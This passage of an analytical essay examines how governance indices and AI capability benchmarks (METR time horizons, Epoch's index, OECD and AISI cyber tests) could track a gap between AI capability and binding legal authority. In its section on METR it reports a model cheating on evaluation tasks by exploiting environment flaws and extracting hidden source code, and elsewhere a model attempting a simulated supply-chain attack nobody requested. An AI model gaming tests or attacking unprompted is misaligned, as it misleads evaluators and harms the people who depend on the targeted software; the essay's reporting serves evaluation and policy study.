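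The most recent data in such collections need particular care. In the Igarapé database, new instruments fell from 98 in 2023 to 77 in 2024, but the institute warns that the drop may reflect outdated sources. A tracker based on these counts could therefore show a slowdown in policymaking when there was only a delay in data entry.

### Scoring countries

Country indices also measure whether governments have the institutions to carry out their laws. The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by a South African think tank, compares 135 countries. Its second edition covers evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. A local expert in each country collected evidence on laws and policies, civil society and general conditions, for a total of more than 68,000 data points. The indicators cover five areas, including labour and skills, and the use of AI in public services.

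*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's announcement of the results, reports an average score of about 35 out of 100. The average is 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. Norway leads with 74.66, while the United States has 53.34 and China 43.58.

The index's separate figures on legal force and implementation are more useful here than its total score, and a count of laws would not provide them. In the Global South, the framework is non-binding in 78% of the cases where one covers a topic, compared with 42% in the Global North. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework.

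Implementation is still broader than enforcement, because the index counts budgets, programmes and consultations as evidence, as well as oversight bodies. In Africa, 65.52% of frameworks on labour and skills show implementation, compared with 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. One plausible reason is that starting a training programme is easier than building an inspectorate.

The index also covers human rights in general, including children's rights, gender equality and local languages, so a high score is weak evidence of control over frontier developers. Eleven of its fifteen top-ranked countries belong to the EU. If each of them gets credit for the AI Act, one law raises eleven scores, although the European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models for all of them. The index's evidence ends in September 2025, almost a year before the Commission could use its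 enforcement powers over those models.

Whether the gap between the Global North and the Global South narrowed between the two editions depends on how it is measured. The average number of topics that national frameworks cover rose by 88% in the South, from 2.5 to 4.7, and by 35% in the North, from 8.2 to 11.1. The ratio of the North's average to the South's therefore fell from about 3.3 to 2.4, but the difference between them grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

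*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a comparison of seven AI indices, lists the United States at 72.81 in the first edition, almost 20 points above its score in the second. President Trump's revocation of the Biden executive order on AI in January 2025 may explain some of the drop. But the second edition also distinguishes more strictly between having a policy and implementing it, which could lower a country's score even if its policies stayed the same. Scoring the old evidence under the new rules would show how much each contributed.

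The AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation Index) covers fewer countries. According to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*, a consortium of Chinese research institutions built the 2025 edition from 43 legal, institutional and societal indicators. The index sorts countries into four profiles, from "all-round leaders" to "foundation seekers". According to Levy Yeyati, it covers up to 40 countries and has four pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness.

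China comes first with 70.10 points and the United States second with 69.90. The 0.2-point difference is too small to mean much, and slightly different pillar weights could probably reverse it. In the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, China ranked 32nd and the United States fifth.

Because AGILE scores include a development pillar, a country's score can rise when its AI industry grows, even if its laws stay the same. Comparing these scores with AI capability would therefore count AI progress on both sides and could make governance seem to keep up. An analyst measuring the gap between AI and the law would have to remove that pillar first.

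Averaging the remaining pillars can also hide differences between them. Levy Yeyati's tables show a correlation of −0.34 between AGILE's scores for governance environment and governance instruments, so countries that score higher on one tend to score somewhat lower on the other.

The World Economic Forum reports that countries with publicly available data on AI governance score markedly higher on institutional maturity, and concludes that transparency drives progress. That may be true, but these countries could also score higher because researchers can only credit institutions they can find. A country that starts publishing its rules in English could improve its score without changing the rules.

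### Scoring coverage of risks

A matrix posted online in 2026 covers the content of the texts in more detail. Its author chose 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at an AI safety summit in 2023. Each instrument gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of 29 kinds of risk, for 609 scores in total.

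For each cell, the scorer looks for passages in one instrument that relate to one risk, then applies the rule below. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Score | Rule | Example for AI-assisted cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention | A declaration that never refers to them |
| 1 | Mentioned, but with no operative provisions | A preamble that warns about them |
| 2 | Specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices | A company policy that requires tests of a model's hacking ability before release |
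| 3 | Specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies | A statute that requires those tests and fines developers who skip them |

A single author scored each text on what it requires and gave no credit for what it implies. The scores, excerpts and reasoning are public, so readers can challenge individual scores. But nobody knows how often a second scorer would agree.

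The mean across all 609 cells is 0.64 out of 3. Averages range from 0.30 for economic risks to 1.04 for alignment and control, which concerns whether AI systems do what people intend. The author also grouped the 29 risks into eight domains. In that grouping, 58% of cells scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Nearly all the top scores went to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

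Company policies outscored the AI Act on some frontier risks. Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's safety framework both averaged 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict, while the AI Act averaged 1.3 and 0.5 respectively. The difference is plausible as a finding about coverage, since developers write these policies for frontier models, while the Act also covers credit scoring and toys. But legislators tend to leave technical detail to standards and codes of practice, so a scorer who reads only the statute may underestimate what the law requires.

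The companies scored much lower on economic risks, with Anthropic at 0.3 and Google DeepMind at 0.0. The author argues that the policies are strongest where safety serves the companies' commercial interests and weakest on matters such as market concentration, where the companies are part of the problem.

The published company scores seem inconsistent. The author writes that no company policy scored 3 on any risk, but an average of 2.3 requires at least one score above 2. The scoring rule may have caused the confusion because it counts "oversight bodies" as enforcement without requiring them to be public, so a company's internal safety board might have earned a 3.

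Averaging also hides whether anyone can enforce the provisions. Suppose a company policy scores 2 on three risks, while a statute scores 3 on two and 0 on the third. Both average 2, but only the statute gives a public body power over the company.

A tracker based on the overall mean can move in the wrong direction. If governments signed a declaration that mentioned all 29 risks but required nothing, adding it to the matrix would raise the mean from 0.64 to about 0.66. Adding a narrow but enforceable law that scored 3 on one risk and 0 on the other 28 would instead lower the mean to about 0.62.

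Averaging the scores is also open to a mathematical objection, because a mean treats the steps between scores as equal. The scores are ordinal, so only their order has meaning. Requiring something goes further than mentioning it, and making the requirement enforceable goes further still, but nothing shows that these two steps are the same size.

The number of cells that score 3 would track binding authority better than the mean does, provided that a 3 required the enforcer to be a public body. The count would still miss older laws, because the matrix includes only prominent AI governance instruments. A 3 also means only that the text provides for enforcement, not that anyone has enforced it.

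### Why the readiness indices disagree

Analysts often quote Levy Yeyati's finding that leading AI-readiness indices correlate at only 33% to 47% on average. The figure comes from a working paper published by Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in November 2025. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a peer-reviewed version from the Inter-American Development Bank, repeats it.

It looks like a range, but it's actually two averages. Levy Yeyati first compared five indices and found an average correlation of 0.47. He then added AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, and the average fell to 0.33. The five original indices form 10 pairs and all seven form 21, so the 11 new pairs must average only about 0.20. (A note in the appendix attributes the fall to AGILE alone, but the main text attributes it to both additions.)

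The 33% and 47% figures are correlations, not rates of agreement. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two sets have in common, so a pair with a correlation of 0.47 shares about 22%.

The correlations between individual pairs also vary widely around the averages. The Oxford Insights and International Monetary Fund (IMF) indices correlate at 0.93, so they rank countries similarly. The index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, correlates at only 0.05 with the digital index of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Stanford's index and the Global Index on Responsible AI correlate at −0.44. The table below shows what Levy Yeyati thinks each index emphasises and where each index places three countries.

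| Index | Main emphasis | Countries ranked | China | India | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | Government's ability to use AI | 183 | 23 | 45 | 21 |
| Tortoise Media | Companies, talent and investment | 83 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| Stanford | Research and notable models | 36 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| OECD | Digital skills and access in general | 44 | 11 | 25 | 2 |
| IMF | Ability to cope with disruption from AI | 191 | 29 | 65 | 5 |
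| AGILE | AI governance and development | 40 | 1 | 34 | Not covered |
| Responsible AI, first edition | Human rights and responsible AI | 138 | 32 | 25 | 6 |

These ranks are easy to misread because the lists have different lengths. India's 34th place on AGILE is in the bottom fifth of 40 countries, while its 65th place on the IMF index is in the top 35% of 191.

The indices disagree largely because they measure different things under similar names. Levy Yeyati distinguishes readiness, the capacity to adopt AI, from preparedness, the capacity to adapt to its effects. A country with good data centres and weak unemployment insurance could score well on readiness and badly on preparedness. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts the indices into two groups by focus. One group emphasises AI development, adoption and economic or technical preparedness,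 so a country with very little AI law could rank highly on an index in that group.

The indices disagree even when they try to measure the same thing, so different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Across six of them, scores for innovation and research have an average correlation of 0.58. Some of the remaining difference comes from timing, since Levy Yeyati compared editions from 2023 to 2025. The researchers who build the indices also use different sources, from official statistics to opinion surveys, and tend to overlook work that isn't documented in English.

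Some of the low correlations may also reflect which countries were compared. Levy Yeyati calculated each correlation from the countries that both indices cover. Stanford's index covers only 36, many of them already leaders in AI, and correlations often shrink within such a similar group. Height and weight, for example, are less closely correlated among professional basketball players than among adults in general.

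Levy Yeyati also blames the use of one framework for countries as different as Norway and Nigeria. That could make every index unfair to poorer countries, but it doesn't by itself explain why the indices differ, since they could all be biased in the same way. The cybersecurity paper *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites the 33–47% figure and attributes part of the disagreement to inequalities within countries that national scores hide. Neither the working paper nor the summary of the 2026 version includes this among its five causes.

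For tracking law, the correlations between governance scores matter more than those between whole indices, and they are less discouraging. The Oxford Insights score for governance and ethics and the IMF score for regulation and ethics correlate at 0.85. Both correlate at over 0.7 with the Responsible AI index's score for government frameworks. AGILE's score for governance instruments is the exception, correlating at only 0.15 with the Oxford Insights score.

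Several indices could agree because they all partly reflect national wealth, since richer countries tend to have better-funded institutions of every kind. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that they measure legal authority. Levy Yeyati found that income per person, together with whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean, accounts for 39% of the variation in the overall Oxford Insights scores and 43% in the IMF's.

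Governments can also raise their scores deliberately. Levy Yeyati calls this "investing for the index" and cites Saudi Arabia's AI strategy, which aims to rank the country among the world's top 15 in AI. He also mentions anecdotal evidence that several Latin American governments published national strategies, often in English, to become more visible in the rankings, with almost no money to carry them out. Their scores would still rise on an index that gives points for publishing a strategy.

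## How AI capability is measured, and on what scale

AI capability looks easier to score than law because models can be tested directly. Four published series could provide the capability data for a gap tracker: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the OECD's AI Capability Indicators and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. They use different units, and each series' unit limits what anyone can conclude from a change in its scores.

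An ordinal scale, like the 0-to-3 scores for legal texts, gives only an order. An interval scale also has equal steps, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one sprinter's speed is twice another's. An ordinal scale is enough to show that one model is better than another, but showing that progress is speeding up requires at least an interval scale, because an analyst has to compare the sizes of two gains.

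### Task length in human hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known series. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and estimates from their successful attempts how long each one takes a person. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, checks for cheating and fits a curve to the results. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, writes the curve as:

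P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and α controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the chance is 80% for a task a quarter of that length.

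The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would be slower than an experienced colleague.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the revision, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with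 its current tasks.

Hours form a ratio scale, but equal increases or equal doublings in hours need not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of fast doublings could partly reflect models moving through that easier range.

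In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work. A bias that multiplied all the human times by the same factor would distort the stated hours but not the doubling time.

The bias may change, though, when METR adds tasks whose human completion times come from a different source. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the update, also warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

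### Points on the Epoch index

Individual benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, wear out quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The research institute Epoch AI gets round this by combining about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula resembles METR's:

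score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. When α is 1, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 73% puts the model one unit above that level, and 88% puts it two units above. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores, so it can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests.

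GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, gives it 167. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, which is no more of a problem than it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. An earlier version of the index scored GPT-5 at 2.7.

The equal steps that make the index look like an interval scale come from the assumed shape of the curve. Lewis cites a comparison in which a straight line with its ends cut off fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve. Changing the curve mostly alters small gaps between models, not the broad trend. Both versions assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, though it can be shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores can show only which model is ahead.

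### Expert levels and cyber tests

The OECD's indicators are explicitly ordinal. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, creativity and robotics. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, and level 5 describes AI that matches all aspects of the human ability. A core group of 30 specialists developed the scales, using test results where they existed and expert judgement where they didn't.

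The steps between levels are not necessarily equal, and two systems at the same level can differ greatly. The OECD put both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, although the chatbot has better social memory and only the robot has a body. The OECD rated the best language models at about level 3 for language. These ratings date from November 2024, before GPT-5, so they are too old to describe AI in December 2026. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. Even if the ratings are updated regularly, a model could improve greatly without reaching the next level.

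The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the narrower ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measured cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, as METR does, and estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) put newer models above the earlier trend. This series uses a ratio scale in hours, but the same doubt remains about whether each doubling is an equal gain.

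AISI also reports success rates. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked the models to attack those targets, so the rates reflect both their ability and their tendency to try. The more than fourfold increase therefore doesn't measure the change in hacking ability alone.

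### Why general capability has no good vertical axis

Lewis argues that no existing chart of general AI capability has a vertical axis on which equal distances mean equal improvements. A test score is a proxy for a skill, and that skill is a proxy for the broader ability people care about. If these links are loose, scores can still rank people but can't show how much better one is than another. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. The second link can be loose even when the skill is measured exactly. Running speed has a true zero and helps footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer.

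Treating capability as proportional to time horizon can give strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. On a proportional scale, the 426-minute increase between these two versions of one product would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

An analyst can avoid that conclusion by plotting the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the curve look much more like the ECI's steady climb. Lewis gives a psychological reason for doing so. The time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so exponential growth in horizons may partly reflect how people respond to difficulty. But one could also argue that employers pay for time, and that a model able to do tasks twice as long is twice as useful. The test results can't settle which axis is right, and the choice can affect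 whether the gap between AI capabilities and the law appears to widen.

One argument for using these series anyway is that they agree on which models are better and on when progress changed. Rankings stay the same under any rescaling that preserves order. If several measures with different distortions all show progress speeding up in the same year, a real change in AI is a natural explanation. The ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon correlate well, and both show faster growth from about 2024. Epoch found the same change in a set of maths benchmarks.

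This reply is weaker the less independent the series are, and some are clearly not independent. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its values directly from METR, so a tracker that counted both publishers would count one measurement twice. Lewis also suggests that the ECI and METR's series share a design flaw. In 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and benchmark designers began releasing many more tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning.

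Multi-step tests magnify small differences in per-step reliability. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of completing a ten-step task from about 35% to about 60%. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, and most of the longer ones have many steps. Its scores began to rise faster around the time models had mastered the short tasks. In the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no acceleration.

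Lewis admits that this is far from proof, since the tests could have become sharper while AI progress also sped up. But it weakens the evidence for acceleration much more than the evidence for how models rank, because a sharper test should still put the better model ahead.

Records of real work offer a partial check, because they don't depend on the same benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. These are the company's own estimates, but they confirm the direction. They also suggest a 50% horizon of only a few hours on this work, far below METR's readings for the best models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of the METR and ECI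 trends greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks, and that the discrepancy is growing. A tracker can therefore report with some confidence that capability is rising, but should be much more cautious about how fast.

### Three readings for one model

METR's method needs tasks that a model can't do, because they set an upper limit on its horizon. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, that limit becomes very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

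In June 2026 a second problem made the reading for GPT-5.6 Sol almost meaningless. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden methods, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
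|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the choice of how to treat cheating changes the result as much as 18 months of progress would. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the upper limit in that row exceeds five years of full-time work.

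Each treatment has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That may be a sensible judgement about risk, but because it already relies partly on the trend, a tracker can't use it as evidence that the trend continued.

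### The capabilities that laws name

Laws on frontier AI mostly address particular dangers, not general capability. California's SB 53, for example, names expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, and an AI evading the control of its developer or user. General capability is related to these dangers because models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. But a model's ECI score could rise entirely because of better maths, and a model could become much better at finding security flaws without its score changing.

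Cyber capability is the easiest of these dangers to follow in public because of AISI's tests and developers' own reports. Weapons capability is harder to follow because publishing the details of a realistic test could help someone build a weapon, so outsiders mostly get a developer's summary.

METR's time horizon estimates whether an AI agent could complete a long task, but to regulate autonomous action, a regulator also needs to know whether the agent would stay within its instructions. METR's standard scoring counts GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, yet breaking the rules of a test environment is close to the behaviour that worries legislators. A governance tracker should therefore record such cheating separately from the capability score.

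Lewis recommends replacing broad questions about AI with specific ones and answering them with evidence in its own units. For cyber risk, that evidence could include incidents, insurance premiums and newly discovered software flaws as well as test results. This approach suits a tracker of binding authority because an analyst can match each danger to the public body with power over it.

### Released models and internal ones

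METR's public chart covers only released models, and not all of them. A copy from September 2026 had no reading for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The most capable models may also be unreleased. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and saw scores for three models better than any the public had used.

These models changed the apparent pace of progress. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had previously reported 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The newsletter writer thezvi,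 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

The 1.9 figure also depends on equal steps on the index representing equal gains in capability. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and promises stronger security and monitoring by then. Measuring progress against a threshold defined as a rate requires an interval scale, and METR's estimate is close enough to two that a different choice of curve or benchmarks could put it above two. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

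Public evidence is thinnest for internal models, where legal authority is also most contested.

| Capability | Why a governance tracker needs it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| General, released models | To follow the broad trend and notice when tests become outdated | Regular scores from METR and Epoch, with gaps and delays |
| Named dangers, released models | To compare with specific legal duties and powers | Some cyber results, but mostly summaries for weapons |
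| General, internal models | To learn of advances before release | Occasional company figures and outside reviews |
| Named dangers, internal models | To judge whether regulators can act before release | Selected test results, and incidents that become public |

Measures of specific dangerous capabilities matter most to a governance tracker, which should list released and internal models separately. An analyst who has only public data should record when each model was tested and when it was released, and mark internal capability as unknown where nobody has reported it. Repeating the last public score would suggest that capability had not advanced, when newer results may simply not have been disclosed.

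Better data on internal models depends partly on the law. Anthropic invited METR in and had the right to redact non-public information from the report. Infobae says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. OpenAI argues that AI companies should be legally required to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Such a requirement would add to binding authority and could reveal that capability was further ahead than the public series had shown.

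## Four meanings of the gap, and when they disagree

People who say the gap between AI and the law is widening could mean any of four things: a difference between two scores, a ratio of those scores, a delay in months, or a shortage of legal powers over particular dangers. These measures can move in opposite directions over the same period, so nobody can check the claim without knowing which one the speaker means.

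In the table, C is a score for AI capability and A is a score for binding authority.

| Meaning | Definition | The gap widens when |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | C − A | C gains more points than A |
| Ratio | C ÷ A | C grows by a larger percentage than A |
| Legal lag | Months from the appearance of a capability to a matching legal power, or to its first use | The law takes longer to reach newer capabilities than it took to reach older ones |
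| Coverage | Share of listed dangerous capabilities for which a usable legal power exists | The share falls |

### Capability minus control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the gap as a difference. Their paper examines how AI could contribute to a permanent catastrophe, and it compares what AI can do with people's ability to control it:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

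C_AI(t) is the AI capabilities that could have serious consequences at time t. C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments, other institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. Control in this sense is much broader than binding authority, since a developer can add to it by improving its own monitoring software without any regulator gaining a new power.

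If capability rises faster than control, G grows. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this follows from the notation and is not evidence that capability is outpacing control. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so they treat the formula as shorthand and put no numbers into it.

They also caution that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate. Existing safeguards may have margin to spare, while a gap that stays the same may have been unsafe all along. An analyst would need a threshold for G to judge whether control is adequate, and the paper doesn't set one.

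Subtracting one score from another also requires both to be in the same unit. Analysts often rescale each index to run from 0 to 1, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't make unrelated indices comparable. Suppose an analyst sets each index to 0 at its lowest value in the past ten years and to 1 at its highest. If both rose throughout, the gap is zero in the first and last years, however quickly either one grew.

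*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calculated a difference of this kind from real data. It compared 684 enacted or proposed US federal documents on AI with the opinions of 272 experts, who rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable each of 14 sectors, such as finance or healthcare, was to each of 24 AI risks.

For each pair of sector and risk, the researchers subtract 1 from the average vulnerability rating and divide by 4, which gives a number between 0 and 1. They then calculate what share of the documents that mention the risk also mention the sector. The gap is the first number minus the second. For example, if experts rated a sector's vulnerability to a risk at 4 and 30% of the documents that mention the risk also mentioned the sector, the gap would be 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

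Another version of the score also accounts for how fully the documents discuss the sector. If all the documents in this example mentioned the sector only briefly, the gap would rise to about 0.58. That figure depends on a minimum value of 0.1, which the researchers chose so that brief mentions would still count. With a minimum of 0.05, which they also tried, the gap would be about 0.63.

Hung and colleagues warn that expert ratings and shares of documents aren't directly comparable, so their scores can rank sectors but can't show how large any gap is. Most of the gaps are positive by construction, because experts rated most sectors as fairly vulnerable and few documents mention every sector. Each sector's final score also averages the squares of its 24 gaps, which removes the minus signs. A sector that gets far more attention than its vulnerability suggests can therefore score as high as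 one that gets far less.

Their comparison is still useful for deciding where to look for gaps. Finance and healthcare received less attention in AI documents than public administration and national security, although experts considered them highly vulnerable. But the set of documents mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, so the researchers don't conclude that either sector lacks adequate rules.

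### When the difference widens and the ratio narrows

Even if both scores were perfectly accurate, the difference and the ratio could disagree. In this invented example, capability rises by 10 points and authority by 8.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 100 | 110 | Up 10% |
| Authority | 50 | 58 | Up 16% |
| Difference | 50 | 52 | Widens |
| Ratio | 2.00 | 1.90 | Narrows |

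The difference widens because capability gained more points than authority. The ratio narrows because authority started lower, so its smaller gain was a larger percentage. The two measures disagree for any authority gain between 5 and 10 points. Both would have narrowed if authority had gained more than that, and both would have widened if it had gained less.

This range is wider when authority starts further behind. If authority had started at 10 instead of 50, the measures would have disagreed for any gain between 1 and 10 points. A country with very little AI law could therefore show a narrowing ratio for years while the difference kept growing.

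Neither the difference nor the ratio is more correct in general. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference between logarithms, so choosing between the two measures is much like choosing between an ordinary and a logarithmic axis for a capability chart. But they depend on different properties of the scales.

Whether the difference rises or falls depends on the size of the units. If the publisher of the authority score starts counting in half-points, 50 and 58 become 100 and 116. The ratio still falls, from 1.00 to 0.95, but the difference now falls too, from 0 to −6, although no law has changed.

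Whether the ratio rises or falls depends instead on the scale's zero point. If the publisher adds 50 to every authority score, 50 and 58 become 100 and 108. The difference still rises by 2 points, but the ratio now rises too, from 1.00 to about 1.02.

This rules out some obvious combinations. Epoch AI's capability index has an arbitrary zero, so dividing it by anything gives a meaningless ratio. METR's time horizon has a true zero but no upper limit, whereas many governance indices stop at 100. An authority score of 50 on such an index can at most double. If time horizons double every four months, the ratio of time horizon to authority will be above its starting level once four months have passed, whatever legislatures do.

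### Rescaling scores that only show order

Most scores for law are ordinal, which makes the problem worse. Only the order of ordinal scores has meaning, so any other numbers that keep the same order are equally valid. The table below replaces the authority score of 58 with other values, all above 50 and below 100.

| Authority score after the change | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 58, the original | 50 to 52, widens | 2.00 to 1.90, narrows |
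| 65 | 50 to 45, narrows | 2.00 to 1.69, narrows |
| 52 | 50 to 58, widens | 2.00 to 2.12, widens |

All three rows describe the same events, and the four scores (two for capability and two for authority) are in the same order in each. But the difference moves in opposite directions in the first and second rows, and the ratio moves in opposite directions in the first and third.

A real tracker could easily run into this. Suppose one gives the EU 2 points when duties are in force and 3 points when the Commission can enforce them with fines. In the year the Commission gains that power, AI moves from level 3 to level 4 on a five-level capability scale. The gap is 1 before and after, so the tracker reports no change. If the publisher had given enforcement 4 points, the gap would have narrowed, and if it had given 2.5, the gap would have widened. The publisher can't determine the right number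 from the law or the test results.

Some directional readings hold under every rescaling of this kind. If capability rises while authority stays the same or falls, the difference grows whatever numbers the analyst chooses, and so does the ratio if the scores are positive. A repeal while capability is rising therefore clearly widens the gap. More often, both rise, and ordinal scores can't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

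Even in the clear cases, authority may have grown while its score stays the same, because the score changes only when authority reaches the next level on the scale. An agency that hires 50 model evaluators has become stronger, but its score wouldn't change on a scale with one level for "powers exercisable" and another for "powers used".

### The lag from GPT-4 to the AI Act

Measuring the gap as a length of time avoids these problems, because the same unit applies to both capability and law. Writers use several names for this delay. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) lists "governance latency" among the risks of AI infrastructure, but treats it as a concept and does not measure it.

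To calculate a lag, an analyst has to choose a start and an end. The table gives the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to several stages of the EU's AI Act. Legal 500 and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) confirm the later dates.

| End point | Date | Lag from GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | About 17 months |
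| Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | About 29 months |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | About 41 months |
| Duties begin for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | About 53 months |
| First fine on a model provider under the Act | None found by early December 2026 | More than 44 months so far |

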